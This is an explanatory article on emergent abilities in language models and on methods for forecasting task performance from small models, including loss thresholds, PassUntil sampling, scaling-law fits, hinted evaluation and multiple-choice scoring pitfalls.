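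Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. On three BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, and diverged only at the size where accuracy rose substantially. The log-probability of the right answer alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of when accuracy would rise. Averaging over questions can also hide opposite trends on easy and hard ones.

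### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offer evidence that some abilities have a real threshold. They compared models by pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text) rather than size, because a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on less.

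"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results from more than 30 models on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained with the same data mixture and architecture. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

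Du and colleagues therefore propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. When the amount of training data is fixed, loss falls predictably with model size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size.

To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not real progress.

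Their argument is easy to check. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up four squared errors, and lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not. If each option is correct equally often, its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Neither model uses the question, yet the second has half the Brier score of the first. A falling Brier score is evidence of ability only once it drops below 0.75. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score fell below 0.75 at the same threshold at which accuracy rose.

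They make the same criticism of the LaMDA result. They calculate that only the largest model beat the guessing baseline on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, so the smooth improvement below that baseline would not show ability. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

I find the criticism of the Brier score convincing, but the threshold is less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests. Improvement starts suddenly once the loss falls below 2.2 and is gradual from there. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the flat part on MMLU, because with about 14,000 questions the standard error around a 25% score is only 0.4 percentage points. For the mathematics problems, Du and colleagues report only exact-match accuracy, so the choice of metric could still explain the pattern there.

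The threshold of 2.2 also does not carry over to models trained differently, because pretraining loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. A model that performs at chance on one kind of prompt may still have the ability being tested. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues (2024) showing that further training can unlock abilities that smaller models have but don't display.

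### Gaps between model sizes

A smooth curve can look like a jump when there are few models to plot. In Wei and colleagues' data, the GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The Gopher family goes directly from 7 billion to 280 billion, a 43-fold increase in training compute.

Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, rising from 2% to 50% to 98% over two successive tenfold increases in compute. If only the three models at those points are tested, the change looks sudden. Testing three more models, evenly spaced between the first two on a logarithmic scale, would show a more gradual rise, with scores of about 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

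Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps by combining 77 public models from 21 families. Compute alone is a poor common scale, because some families use it more efficiently than others. They instead compressed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. Within a family, the most important of these numbers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Writing the three numbers as a vector $S$, they modelled accuracy on a new task as approximately

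$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot S + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the task.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the performance of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from training compute alone. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before testing them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves extrapolated well to these too.

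This is stronger evidence of predictability than a smooth edit distance, because the method forecasts accuracy itself. However, many of the forecasts relied on models that already scored slightly above chance. When every available model scores at chance, there is no rise in accuracy to fit a curve to, and any warning would have to come from log-probabilities. The method also predicts a model's performance on another task from its benchmark scores, so forecasting a future model's performance requires forecasting those scores first.

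### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on either original position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures.

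Much of the newer evidence comes from tracking individual models through training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including its vocabulary and average word length, changed abruptly at the same time. But these measures describe the text a model writes, and a change in them does not necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability.

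Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured ability more directly. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each with different random starting values. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, and each had a single correct next token. In the runs they plotted, the probability of that token stayed very small for much of training and then jumped between consecutive saved versions of the model. Neither compounding over a long answer nor all-or-nothing grading can explain the jump, because the measure is the probability of one token.

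The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the model saved just after the jump and copied the attention patterns of 16 components into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that learning these patterns had been the bottleneck.

The timing varied between runs of the same size. Some of the smallest models never learned the number task, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Baherwani and colleagues build on, found a similar pattern on many tasks. Models of the same size tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely, and the share that solved it rose with size. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in each training run while the share of successful runs rises gradually. Large models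 are usually trained only once per size, so chance could determine the size at which the ability seems to appear.

These are small models and simple tasks, and a jump during training is not the same as a jump with scale. A very small probability can also grow a thousandfold and still look like zero on a graph with a linear axis. Researchers would need to plot the logarithm of the probability to find out whether it was rising before the jump.

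## Measuring success rates of one in 100,000 in small models

If an ability grows gradually before it shows up in test scores, an evaluator could find it in small models by sampling them often enough to catch very rare successes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, with up to 100,000 tries per question. They kept the usual criterion for passing, so a more lenient metric can't explain the gradual progress they found.

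The first experiments used four small public models and two BIG-Bench tasks, Emoji Movie (naming a film from a string of emojis) and Date Understanding (answering questions about dates). Both tasks are very hard for models of this size, but with 10,000 random samples per question, the models got most of the questions right at least once.

### Sampling until something passes

Their method, PassUntil, samples replies to a question until $r$ of them have passed, instead of drawing a fixed number. It grades each reply as soon as the model has written it. If reaching $r$ passes took $K$ tries, the estimated success probability is $r/K$. A question that the model answers correctly half the time needs only a few tries, which leaves most of the sampling budget for the hard questions.

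The estimate $r/K$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of $p$ under which the observed result was most probable. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that the $r$-th success comes on try $K$ is

$$\binom{K-1}{r-1}\,p^r(1-p)^{K-r}$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $r/p = (K-r)/(1-p)$, and so $p = r/K$.

Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 to save compute, which makes the estimates noisy and too high on average. With $r = 1$, a model whose true success rate is 0.001 gets an average estimate of about 0.007, because a few early successes pull the average up. With $r = 2$, the average estimate is nearly double the true rate. A simple correction, $(r-1)/(K-1)$, is right on average but needs at least two successes.

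The "infinite resolution" of the title is also limited in practice. Hu and colleagues stopped after 100,000 tries on most tasks and 10,000 on programming problems. If a model never succeeds in those tries, its estimated success rate is zero.

### Why they sampled instead of scoring an answer

Scoring a reference answer would have taken much less compute, but Hu and colleagues rejected it because most tasks have several valid solutions and each solution can be tokenized in several ways.

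The number of valid solutions matters much more for their main task, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which the model must complete a Python function. Any function that passes every unit test counts as correct, whatever its variable names or algorithm, so the string probability of one reference solution may be far below the pass rate.

Unlike scoring, sampling also counts lucky guesses as successes. Some films in Emoji Movie have common words such as "it" as titles, and a reply passed if it contained the title anywhere. On those questions, large models did no better than small ones. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions for this reason, and three of the 50 date questions because the answer was already in the text. They did not apply PassUntil to multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone gives a score well above zero.

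### The task scaling law

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for how the success probability should rise with model size. They started from the usual scaling law for loss, in which the loss on token $i$ of the answer falls with the number of parameters $N$:

$$-\ln p_i = c_i N^{-\alpha_i} + L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. They assumed that $L_i$ is zero, since a good enough model would solve the problem every time, and that every token improves at the same rate $\alpha$. Adding up the losses of all the tokens and writing $c$ for the sum of the $c_i$ gives

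$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

A plot of $\ln(-\ln P)$ against $\ln N$ should therefore be a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Two points determine the line, and extending it gives a forecast of $P$ for a larger model.

Invented numbers show how steep the resulting rise can look. Suppose $-\ln P$ halves with each fourfold increase in size, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. Halving $-\ln P$ is the same as taking the square root of $P$:

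| Relative size | $-\ln P$ | Success probability | Chance of scoring zero in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.003 | 73% |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 1.4 | 0.24 | Almost none |

With 100 samples per model, the two smallest models would probably both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear at size 16, whereas PassUntil could measure the success rates of all four.

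The double logarithm also makes the forecast fairly insensitive to errors in estimates of very low success rates. If the estimate for the smallest model were three times too high, a line through the first two points would predict 0.17 for the largest model instead of 0.24. An estimate of zero, however, can't be plotted because zero has no logarithm.

The derivation assumes that one correct answer is so much more likely than the others that its probability is roughly the success probability. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' reason for sampling instead of scoring reference answers, which was that there are many valid answers. The formula is therefore better seen as a guess about the shape of the curve that has to be checked against the pass rates.

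### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had already used nearly the same formula, with training compute in place of model size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI recorded the forecast before training finished. The formula was

$$-\,\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = a\,C^{-b}$$

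where $C$ is training compute, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, and the average runs over a set of problems.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose result the report plots. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

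OpenAI acknowledged that very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, so it used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once within a large sampling budget. The forecast therefore covers abilities that the small models already had to some degree.

The average logarithm also doesn't determine the average pass rate. A model with an average of $-1$ might solve each problem 37% of the time, or it might always solve half of them and solve the rest 13.5% of the time, for an overall pass rate of 57%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, because pass rates within a group are more alike.

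### What the 0.05% deviation refers to

OpenAI published few details of its method, so Hu and colleagues tested the idea openly. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. Within each series, the models had similar proportions and about 20 training tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the scaling law to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest.

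They made the forecast in two ways. The dataset-level fit averages the success rates over all questions, then draws one line. The instance-level fit draws a line for each question and averages the forecasts. The two forecasts can differ a lot because questions improve at different rates. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard one, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8% at 1.5 billion. An average over both mostly reflects the easy problem, which has little room left to improve, so growth on the hard one barely shows.

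| Task and model series | Actual success rate | Dataset-level forecast | Instance-level forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The deviation of "merely 0.05%" in the abstract is the relative difference between 5.987% and 5.990% in the first row, or 0.003 percentage points. It comes from the best of the eight forecasts. The other instance-level forecasts were off by 3%, 2% and 19% of the actual rate. The 19% error was on Emoji Movie, where the dataset-level forecast was off by 9%.

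Some of the agreement in the first row must be luck. The success rates that Hu and colleagues report for individual HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests they drew 1,600 samples per problem. Even with that many samples on all 164 problems, the measured pass rate would have a standard error of up to 0.8% of its value, which is too large to verify a forecast to within 0.05%.

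The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute, compared with a factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. On two of the tasks, even the largest model succeeded less than once in 250 tries, so those tests show that a small rate can predict another small rate, but not that the method can predict when a model will become useful or dangerous.

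Too few of the small models had succeeded on the hardest questions to fit a line, so Hu and colleagues returned to log-probabilities and scored the reference answers. They extrapolated the loss on each answer to the largest model, then converted it to a success rate using the relation between loss and success on easier questions. The slope of that relation was about 0.22 for HumanEval and 0.96 for Date Understanding, so each task needed its own conversion. Hu and colleagues stress that loss cannot be converted to accuracy without such measurements, and that even then the match is only statistical, because questions with the same loss can have different success rates.

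### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues tested eight more BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must copy an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, performance rose smoothly, but the plot of $\ln(-\ln P)$ against $\ln N$ curved downwards instead of following a straight line, which means that progress sped up as the models grew. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The other three tasks lacked one or two data points because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries.

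This matters for early warning because a straight line fitted to the small models would underestimate the ability of the large ones. Hu and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, the task takes several reasoning steps, and the model must get them all right. In the second, the model contains several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task, and the best one determines the success rate.

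An example with two components shows why the explanations predict opposite curves. Suppose that $-\ln P$ halves with each fourfold increase in size for component A, and falls to a quarter for component B, which starts out much worse:

| Relative size | $-\ln P$ for A | $-\ln P$ for B | Both needed (sum) | Better one enough (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
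| 16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.875 | 0.625 |

On a straight line, $-\ln P$ would shrink by the same factor at every step. If the model needs both components, it shrinks to 30%, then 33%, then 38% of its previous value. Progress slows because the component that improves more slowly eventually limits the success rate. Hu and colleagues prove that this slowdown occurs whenever each reasoning step follows the scaling law, unless all the reasoning steps improve at exactly the same rate. Multi-step reasoning of this kind therefore can't explain the acceleration, although it can make an ordinary accuracy curve look abrupt.

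If success requires only the better component, $-\ln P$ halves at each of the first two steps up in model size, then falls to a quarter of its previous value at the third, because B overtakes A. The smaller models' success rates show no sign of B, so a forecast from the first three sizes would give a success probability of 29% at the fourth, when the true value is 54%.

Curves based on two circuits matched the measurements better than straight lines did. This is weak support, because a formula with more parameters can fit more shapes. Each task also had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside the models. They describe their check as superficial, and they fitted the curves after taking the measurements and did not use them to forecast anything.

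### Pass rates from the likelihood of reference solutions

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined whether the likelihood of reference solutions predicts how often a model solves a problem. Calculating this likelihood takes less compute than repeated sampling, but Hu and colleagues had used it only as an aid. The study used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at several points in training, on 128 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 128 from MATH (competition mathematics).

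Schaeffer and colleagues measured pass-at-$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, for $k$ up to 10,000. They drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each saved model, and up to 32,768 where successes were rare. They estimated that the GSM8K samples cost more than $112,000, but their formula uses 320,000 samples per problem rather than the 32,000 stated in the text, so about $11,000 seems more likely. Scoring the reference solutions instead would take one pass per problem for each saved model, or fewer than 10,000 passes in total.

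They compared three ways of predicting the pass rate: from training compute, from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and from reference solutions. The third formula is

$$-\ln(\text{pass-at-}k) = \xi + B\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa}$$

where $G$ is the probability of the reference solution, averaged over problems, and $\xi$, $B$ and $\kappa$ are fitted separately for each $k$. As written, the average gives almost all the weight to the few problems with the most likely references. Two solutions with probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-30}$ have an average of $5 \times 10^{-11}$, and making the second a billion times more likely would barely change it.

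To test each formula, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it only to models trained with less compute, then predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most. On GSM8K, the fitted constants of the reference formula hardly changed even when the models in the fit used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The formula based on compute needed models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute for one or 100 attempts, and within a factor of about 30 for 10,000 attempts.

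However, stable constants did not lead to better forecasts. All three formulas had similar prediction errors, with the reference formula slightly better for small $k$ and slightly worse for large $k$. On MATH, the reference formula's exponent was stable over a factor of only about 100, compared with 1,000 for the compute formula's exponent. It is not known why the two benchmarks differ, and the formulas were tested on only one family of models.

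The formula is also limited as an early warning because it requires the large model's own reference likelihood, which can't be measured until that model exists. A forecast made before training therefore needs a second extrapolation, from the small models' reference likelihoods to the large model's. Once the large model exists, the formula can save a great deal of sampling.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured the likelihood of reference responses on benchmarks that included GSM8K and HumanEval, because small and medium-sized models score close to zero on them. It used bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the response's probability divided by the response's length in bytes, so that models with different tokenisers can be compared. Results from different model sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text.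 But both quantities are losses, so this result doesn't show how well either predicts the pass rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the likelihood of one reference solution should track the pass rate when a huge number of other solutions are also valid. One possible explanation is that the reference's share of the total probability of success stays fairly constant as models grow. If that share were always one part in a million, the reference's log-probability would rise by exactly as much as the logarithm of the success probability. Pythia models have the same architecture and training data, which makes a stable share more plausible. But a model trained to write solutions in another style could become better at mathematics while the reference became less likely.

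Comparisons between unrelated models suggest that this problem is real. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families on six hard benchmarks, using solutions written by three stronger models. They compared each ranking with the true one by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking the models by a weighted likelihood of the solutions gave a correlation of only 0.33, about the same as ranking them by loss on ordinary web text (0.36). A combination of 80 statistics, including how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five and how uncertain the model was at each position, reached 0.81. However, the combination had to be trained on the known benchmark scores of some of the models, so an evaluator could not apply it to an ability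 for which every score is zero.

Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its accuracy after 18 times as much training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on general loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute. But all ten tests were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and the method was the most accurate on only five. They did not show that it can forecast pass rates on hard problems. They also cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably.

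### Extrapolating from too few samples

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from $n$ samples per question do not determine pass-at-$k$ for any $k$ above $n$, even with an unlimited number of questions. Estimating pass-at-$k$ for a larger $k$ from the pattern of successes therefore depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions.

With one sample per question, a success rate of 10% could mean that the model solves each question 10% of the time, or that it always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the others. With ten attempts per question, the first model would solve 65% of the questions and the second 10%. More samples per question reduce this ambiguity but do not eliminate it. PassUntil avoids this particular problem by sampling the hard questions until an answer passes or the budget runs out.

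### Giving small models part of the answer

The longest successful extrapolation of recent work neither samples until a rare success nor scores a whole solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier by giving the model part of a reference solution, which raised the scores of small models above zero. They showed the model the first part of the solution, or the whole solution with some words masked. A third method added the logits of a stronger "teacher" model to those of the small model before each token was drawn, with a weight $H$:

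$$z = z_{\text{model}} + H\, z_{\text{teacher}}$$

At $H = 0$ the small model works alone, and the teacher takes over as $H$ grows. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt.

For a given model, accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, along an S-shaped curve. More help had much the same effect as more training compute. On GSM8K, models in the Delphi series trained with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula that predicts accuracy from both compute and help, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided accuracy.

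A forecast from the teacher's logits and models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations was within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations, which was 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations still left it 12 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks evaluated, the median error was 4.3 points with the teacher's logits, compared with 21 points for the ordinary scaling law.

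Unlike a reference likelihood, this method gives credit for any correct answer, and the versions that show part of the solution don't need access to probabilities. The method assumes that help and scale remain interchangeable in larger models, which held better for some model families and methods than for others. The comparisons in the main text also leave out cases in which every model, including the largest, scored zero without help. Those cases are needed to estimate how often the method predicts an ability that never appears, which a safety team would need to know before acting on a warning.

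## Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than answer likelihood

Evaluators usually score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option. The probability of the right option, often called its likelihood, tends to rise smoothly with training compute. Accuracy often doesn't rise smoothly, even though evaluators calculate it from the same probabilities.

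In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that most of the predictability is lost at the step where the accuracy calculation includes the wrong options.

### From log-probability to accuracy

Take a question with options $a_1, \dots, a_k$, of which $a_c$ is correct. The evaluator starts with the log-probability of the correct option and turns it into a probability:

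$$P(a_c) = e^{\ln P(a_c)}$$

This probability is usually small, because the option competes with everything else the model could write. The evaluator then divides it by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share:

$$s_c = \frac{P(a_c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i)}$$

Finally, the question scores 1 if $s_c$ is the largest of the $k$ shares and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores.

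The log-probability and the probability depend only on the correct option, but the share depends on all of them. Taking logarithms makes this plain:

$$\ln s_c = \ln P(a_c) - \ln \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i)$$

The share rises only if the correct option's probability grows faster than the total. Suppose a larger model gives the correct option ten times the probability that a smaller model did, but one of the three wrong options gains even more:

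| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.00025 | 0.005 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −6.91 | −4.61 |
| Share of the correct option | 50% | 25% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Score on the question | 1 | 0 |

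The likelihood of the correct answer improves tenfold, but the model switches from right to wrong. This switch cannot be predicted from the first row. It happens because the total probability of the four options grows even more, by a factor of twenty, from 0.002 to 0.04. That growth could come simply from the larger model having learned more about the subject and the kind of answer the question calls for.

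The Brier score does not help here. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used it in 2023 to smooth out apparent jumps in accuracy, and it does avoid the all-or-nothing final step. But evaluators calculate it from the shares:

$$\text{Brier} = (1-s_c)^2 + \sum_{i \neq c} s_i^2$$

Dividing by the total removes the rise from 0.001 to 0.01 from the data, so no later formula can recover it. In the example, the Brier score worsens along with accuracy, rising above the guessing baseline of 0.75.

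### How much regularity each step loses

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The families included Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo, with versions saved at different points in training. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family.

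On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions, regardless of model family. Converting the log-probability to a probability preserves the ranking, so the figure stayed at about 90%. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options lowered the figure to about 40%. Correlations with compute were about the same for the Brier score as for this normalized probability, and lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

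The final drop, from share to accuracy, comes partly from a limit on rank correlation. Even when a question switches cleanly from wrong to right at some level of compute, its score has only two values, so it can't exactly follow a ranking of many models. If a fraction $q$ of the models is above the switch, the highest possible rank correlation is about $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$, which is below 0.75 whenever fewer than a quarter of the models fall on one side. This limit doesn't affect the larger drop from 90% to 40%, because the share is continuous.

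When a question has four options, the model answers correctly if it gives the correct option more than 50% of the probability divided among them, and wrongly if it gives that option less than 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% is right if each of the others has 20%, and wrong if one of them has 60%.

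Averaging over many questions does not remove this problem, although it tends to cancel random measurement errors. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is about as probable as the correct option, and the average probability of wrong options doesn't show how often that happens. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found some support for this approach, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and on a close question a twofold error can be enough to reverse the forecast. The researchers left the forecasting to later work.

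### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat accuracy curve can also hide movement in both directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where accuracy stays flat for a long time and then climbs. They scored each question by $-(1-s_c)^2$, which is 0 when the correct option has the whole share and −1 when it has none. They defined a question's difficulty as its average score among models below the size at which accuracy starts to climb, and grouped the questions by difficulty.

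As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first these trends roughly cancelled, so overall accuracy changed little. It began to improve at about the point where scores on the easiest questions stopped falling, because from then on scores on both groups were rising.

Three Pythia models show the two patterns on single MMLU questions. When asked what is made from cacao seeds, the model with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" 37% of the probability, the one with 160 million gave it 71%, and the one with 1 billion gave it 32%. A harder question asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The correct answer, 7, received 17% of the probability from the smallest model, 4% from the middle one and 8% from the largest.

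Wu and Lo suggest that on the hard questions, models first learn to solve an easier problem that resembles the real one. One question asks how heat does not flow. Smaller models gave their lowest average probability to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", and a higher one to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "not". For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, a known pattern in which the test error of neural networks falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow. They did not test either explanation.

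Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted by difficulty. The plotted trends come from the same small models whose scores decided which questions were easy, so a question could count as easy because those models happened to give the right option a high probability. The easiest MMLU group includes a question about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Smaller models gave the first option, 90%, an average probability of 0.44. This more likely reflects a bias towards option A than knowledge of a 1935 poll.

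The trends also depend on dividing the correct option's probability by the total probability of the listed options. When Wu and Lo used the correct option's probability without this division, scores on the arithmetic and Persian questions no longer fell at any stage. Scores on the hard questions stayed near the bottom of the scale because the models gave all the listed options a probability close to zero. On three tasks where accuracy improves steadily, including ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), they did not find the opposing trends.

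Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models too small to show the climb in accuracy. It divides the questions into three groups, fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, and extends both to higher compute. The average of the two curves is the forecast for the whole test. A straight line fitted to the small models then converts this forecast into accuracy.

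This method predicted the coming rise on MMLU, but an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models' overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

Wu and Lo made these forecasts using information that a real forecaster would not have. They picked the start of the climb by eye, from graphs that included the larger models. They also chose curves to match the trends they had seen, using a second-degree polynomial for hard questions and a fifth-degree one for easy questions. A second-degree polynomial that has started to flatten after a fall must eventually rise, whether or not larger models will ever learn to answer the questions. Higher-degree polynomials forecast badly. Starting the forecast from somewhat smaller models usually gave a similar curve, which is more encouraging, but the method still needs a test on a task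 whose climb has not yet happened.

### Option letters and written answers

Many tests list the options in the prompt as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this made sense for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, because their free replies were often impossible to interpret as an answer. Developers have since trained most models to reply in conversation, and such a model may begin with "Sure" instead of a letter, or decline to answer.

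Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95 as the first token, C has 0.02 and A has 0.01. An evaluator who compares only the listed options records C as the answer, and the comparison hides the fact that only a few percent of the model's replies begin with any of those options. Most of the replies that begin with "Sure" may go on to choose A.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the letter a model rates most likely differs from the option it chooses in its written reply. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions, told them to reply with a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. They repeated this with the options in ten different orders.

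| Model | Different option chosen | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can disagree on individual questions even when their overall accuracies are similar. For Mixtral, the accuracies differ by 0.4 percentage points, but the methods disagree on 9% of questions. In some of these cases only the letter is right, in others only the written answer is right, and in the rest both are wrong in different ways. Using letter probabilities to identify which facts a model knows would therefore produce more mistakes than the overall accuracy suggests.

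The gap was wider on 414 survey questions about public issues. When the prompt only asked the model to select one option, Llama 2 7B's written answer differed from its most likely letter 66.2% of the time. Refusals accounted for much of this, but a considerable part had other causes. One was an example in the prompt that ended in "Answer: C". C was Llama 2 70B's most likely letter on about 85% of questions with that example, and on 32% when the prompt asked for a letter without an example. The model's written answers were more evenly spread across the options.

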